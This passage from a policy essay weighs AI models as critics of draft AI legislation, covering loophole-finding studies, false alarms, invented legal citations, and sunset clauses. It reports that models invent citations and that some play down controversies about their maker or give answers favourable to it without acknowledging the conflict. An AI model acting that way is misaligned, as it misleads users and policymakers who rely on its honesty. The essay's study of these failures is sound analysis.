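In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to legislation. They took 32 real sets of rules with known loopholes and removed the amendments that had closed them. They then trained a model to get the best outcome under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61 percent of the removed amendments. Under an airline's ticket rules, for example, it suggested buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city, getting off at the stopover and carrying only hand luggage.

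Some of these public loopholes may have been in the model's training data, but it also found about 52 percent of the loopholes researchers had planted in invented rules. When they asked the model to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. A convenor would therefore do better to ask a model how a company could profit most under the bill than to ask whether the bill has loopholes. Special training might not be essential, because sampling many answers from the model without it matched 54 percent of the amendments.

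In five of the rule systems, the researchers kept closing loopholes for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding more. Sponsors should repeat the search on every redraft, because a repair can leave a new way around the rule. The researchers simulated the consequences of each strategy, so a lawyer would still have to check whether the strategy would work in practice.

#### False alarms and invented cases

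Checking matters because models can accept schemes that fail. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, altered 36 known tax-avoidance schemes so that none could work. Three leading models of the time still each judged between 12 and 20 of them potentially viable. But one earlier model invented a scheme that appeared new and workable.

Models can also report too much. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used a model to search 20 Greek laws for ambiguities, and it flagged 312, about 16 per law. Vague wording such as "reasonable timeframe" was the most common kind, but legislators often choose such wording to leave room for judgement. If sponsors had to answer every flag, they could miss the real faults.

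AI tools can also invent legal sources. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites tests in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. It also reports that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best model of mid-2024. Printing a source beside each answer does not solve this. In *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), 24 people used an AI system to ask questions about two AI bills, and they rarely followed its citations to the passages themselves. A named human critic should therefore take responsibility for each AI objection, after reading the clause it concerns and every case it relies on.

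#### When the bill would regulate the model's maker

The writer examined the Great American AI Act with help from a model made by Anthropic, a company the act would have regulated. Nothing suggests that this conflict of interest affected the results, but research on other subjects gives reason to worry that it could have. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and found that some companies' models played down controversies about their maker. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, in questions that mentioned an investment in a particular company. Claude models gave answers more favourable to Anthropic, GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models leaned slightly against Google. Claude's answers often mentioned the conflict of interest but did not acknowledge its influence.

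Using models from several companies would balance these biases when the companies disagree, but it would help less with a licensing bill that all of them disliked. The convenor could add an open-weight model from a developer the bill doesn't cover, and test for bias by changing the name of the company a clause affects. The convenor should also pay for the computing. OpenAI donated it for the conference that reviewed 22,977 papers, but a review of one bill would cost too little to justify accepting a gift from a company the bill covers.

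AI critics should join the 16 people without replacing any of them, because human checking can remove a biased objection but cannot restore one that a model left out.

### Adopting first and correcting later

The alternative is to pass an imperfect rule quickly and fix it once it is in force. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A pilot scheme tries the rule on a few companies, and a scheduled review requires a report on how it has worked. *Can we rely on law* suggests the US Bureau of Industry and Security as a model, since it often regulates first and collects comments afterwards, but concedes that this can confuse the companies that must comply.

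Correcting a law in use works best when its faults show quickly and officials can easily undo them. If the Great American AI Act's broad definition of an incident had brought in thousands of trivial reports, officials would have known within weeks and could have changed the form. They would also have learned how many reports to expect, which they could not have learned from an essay. A delayed start makes correction easier. The SAFE AI Act draft postpones most duties for 18 months, so critics could complete a review after the law passed but before those duties took effect.

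Institutions are harder to undo. Once a law creates licensed auditors, they will have staff, clients and a reason to lobby for its renewal. Sunset clauses often fail to force a real choice. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act an end date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A sunset can also end a law that people want to keep. Industry and the administration both wanted to continue legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks, but the protections lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown.

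Correcting a rule later is least reliable for rare catastrophes, because a useless rule can look successful for years. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Five years would pass without one about 95 percent of the time if the law did nothing, and about 97.5 percent of the time if it halved the risk. A scheduled review after five quiet years would therefore have little evidence of whether the law worked. Reports of near misses would give faster feedback if companies noticed them and reported them honestly. Some mistakes would also be permanent, such as approving an open-weight model that turned out to be dangerous.

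Sponsors in a hurry could split their bill along these lines. Reporting forms and fees could start at once, with a review after a year. The power to approve models, the auditors' licences and any override of state law would go through the 12-week review first.
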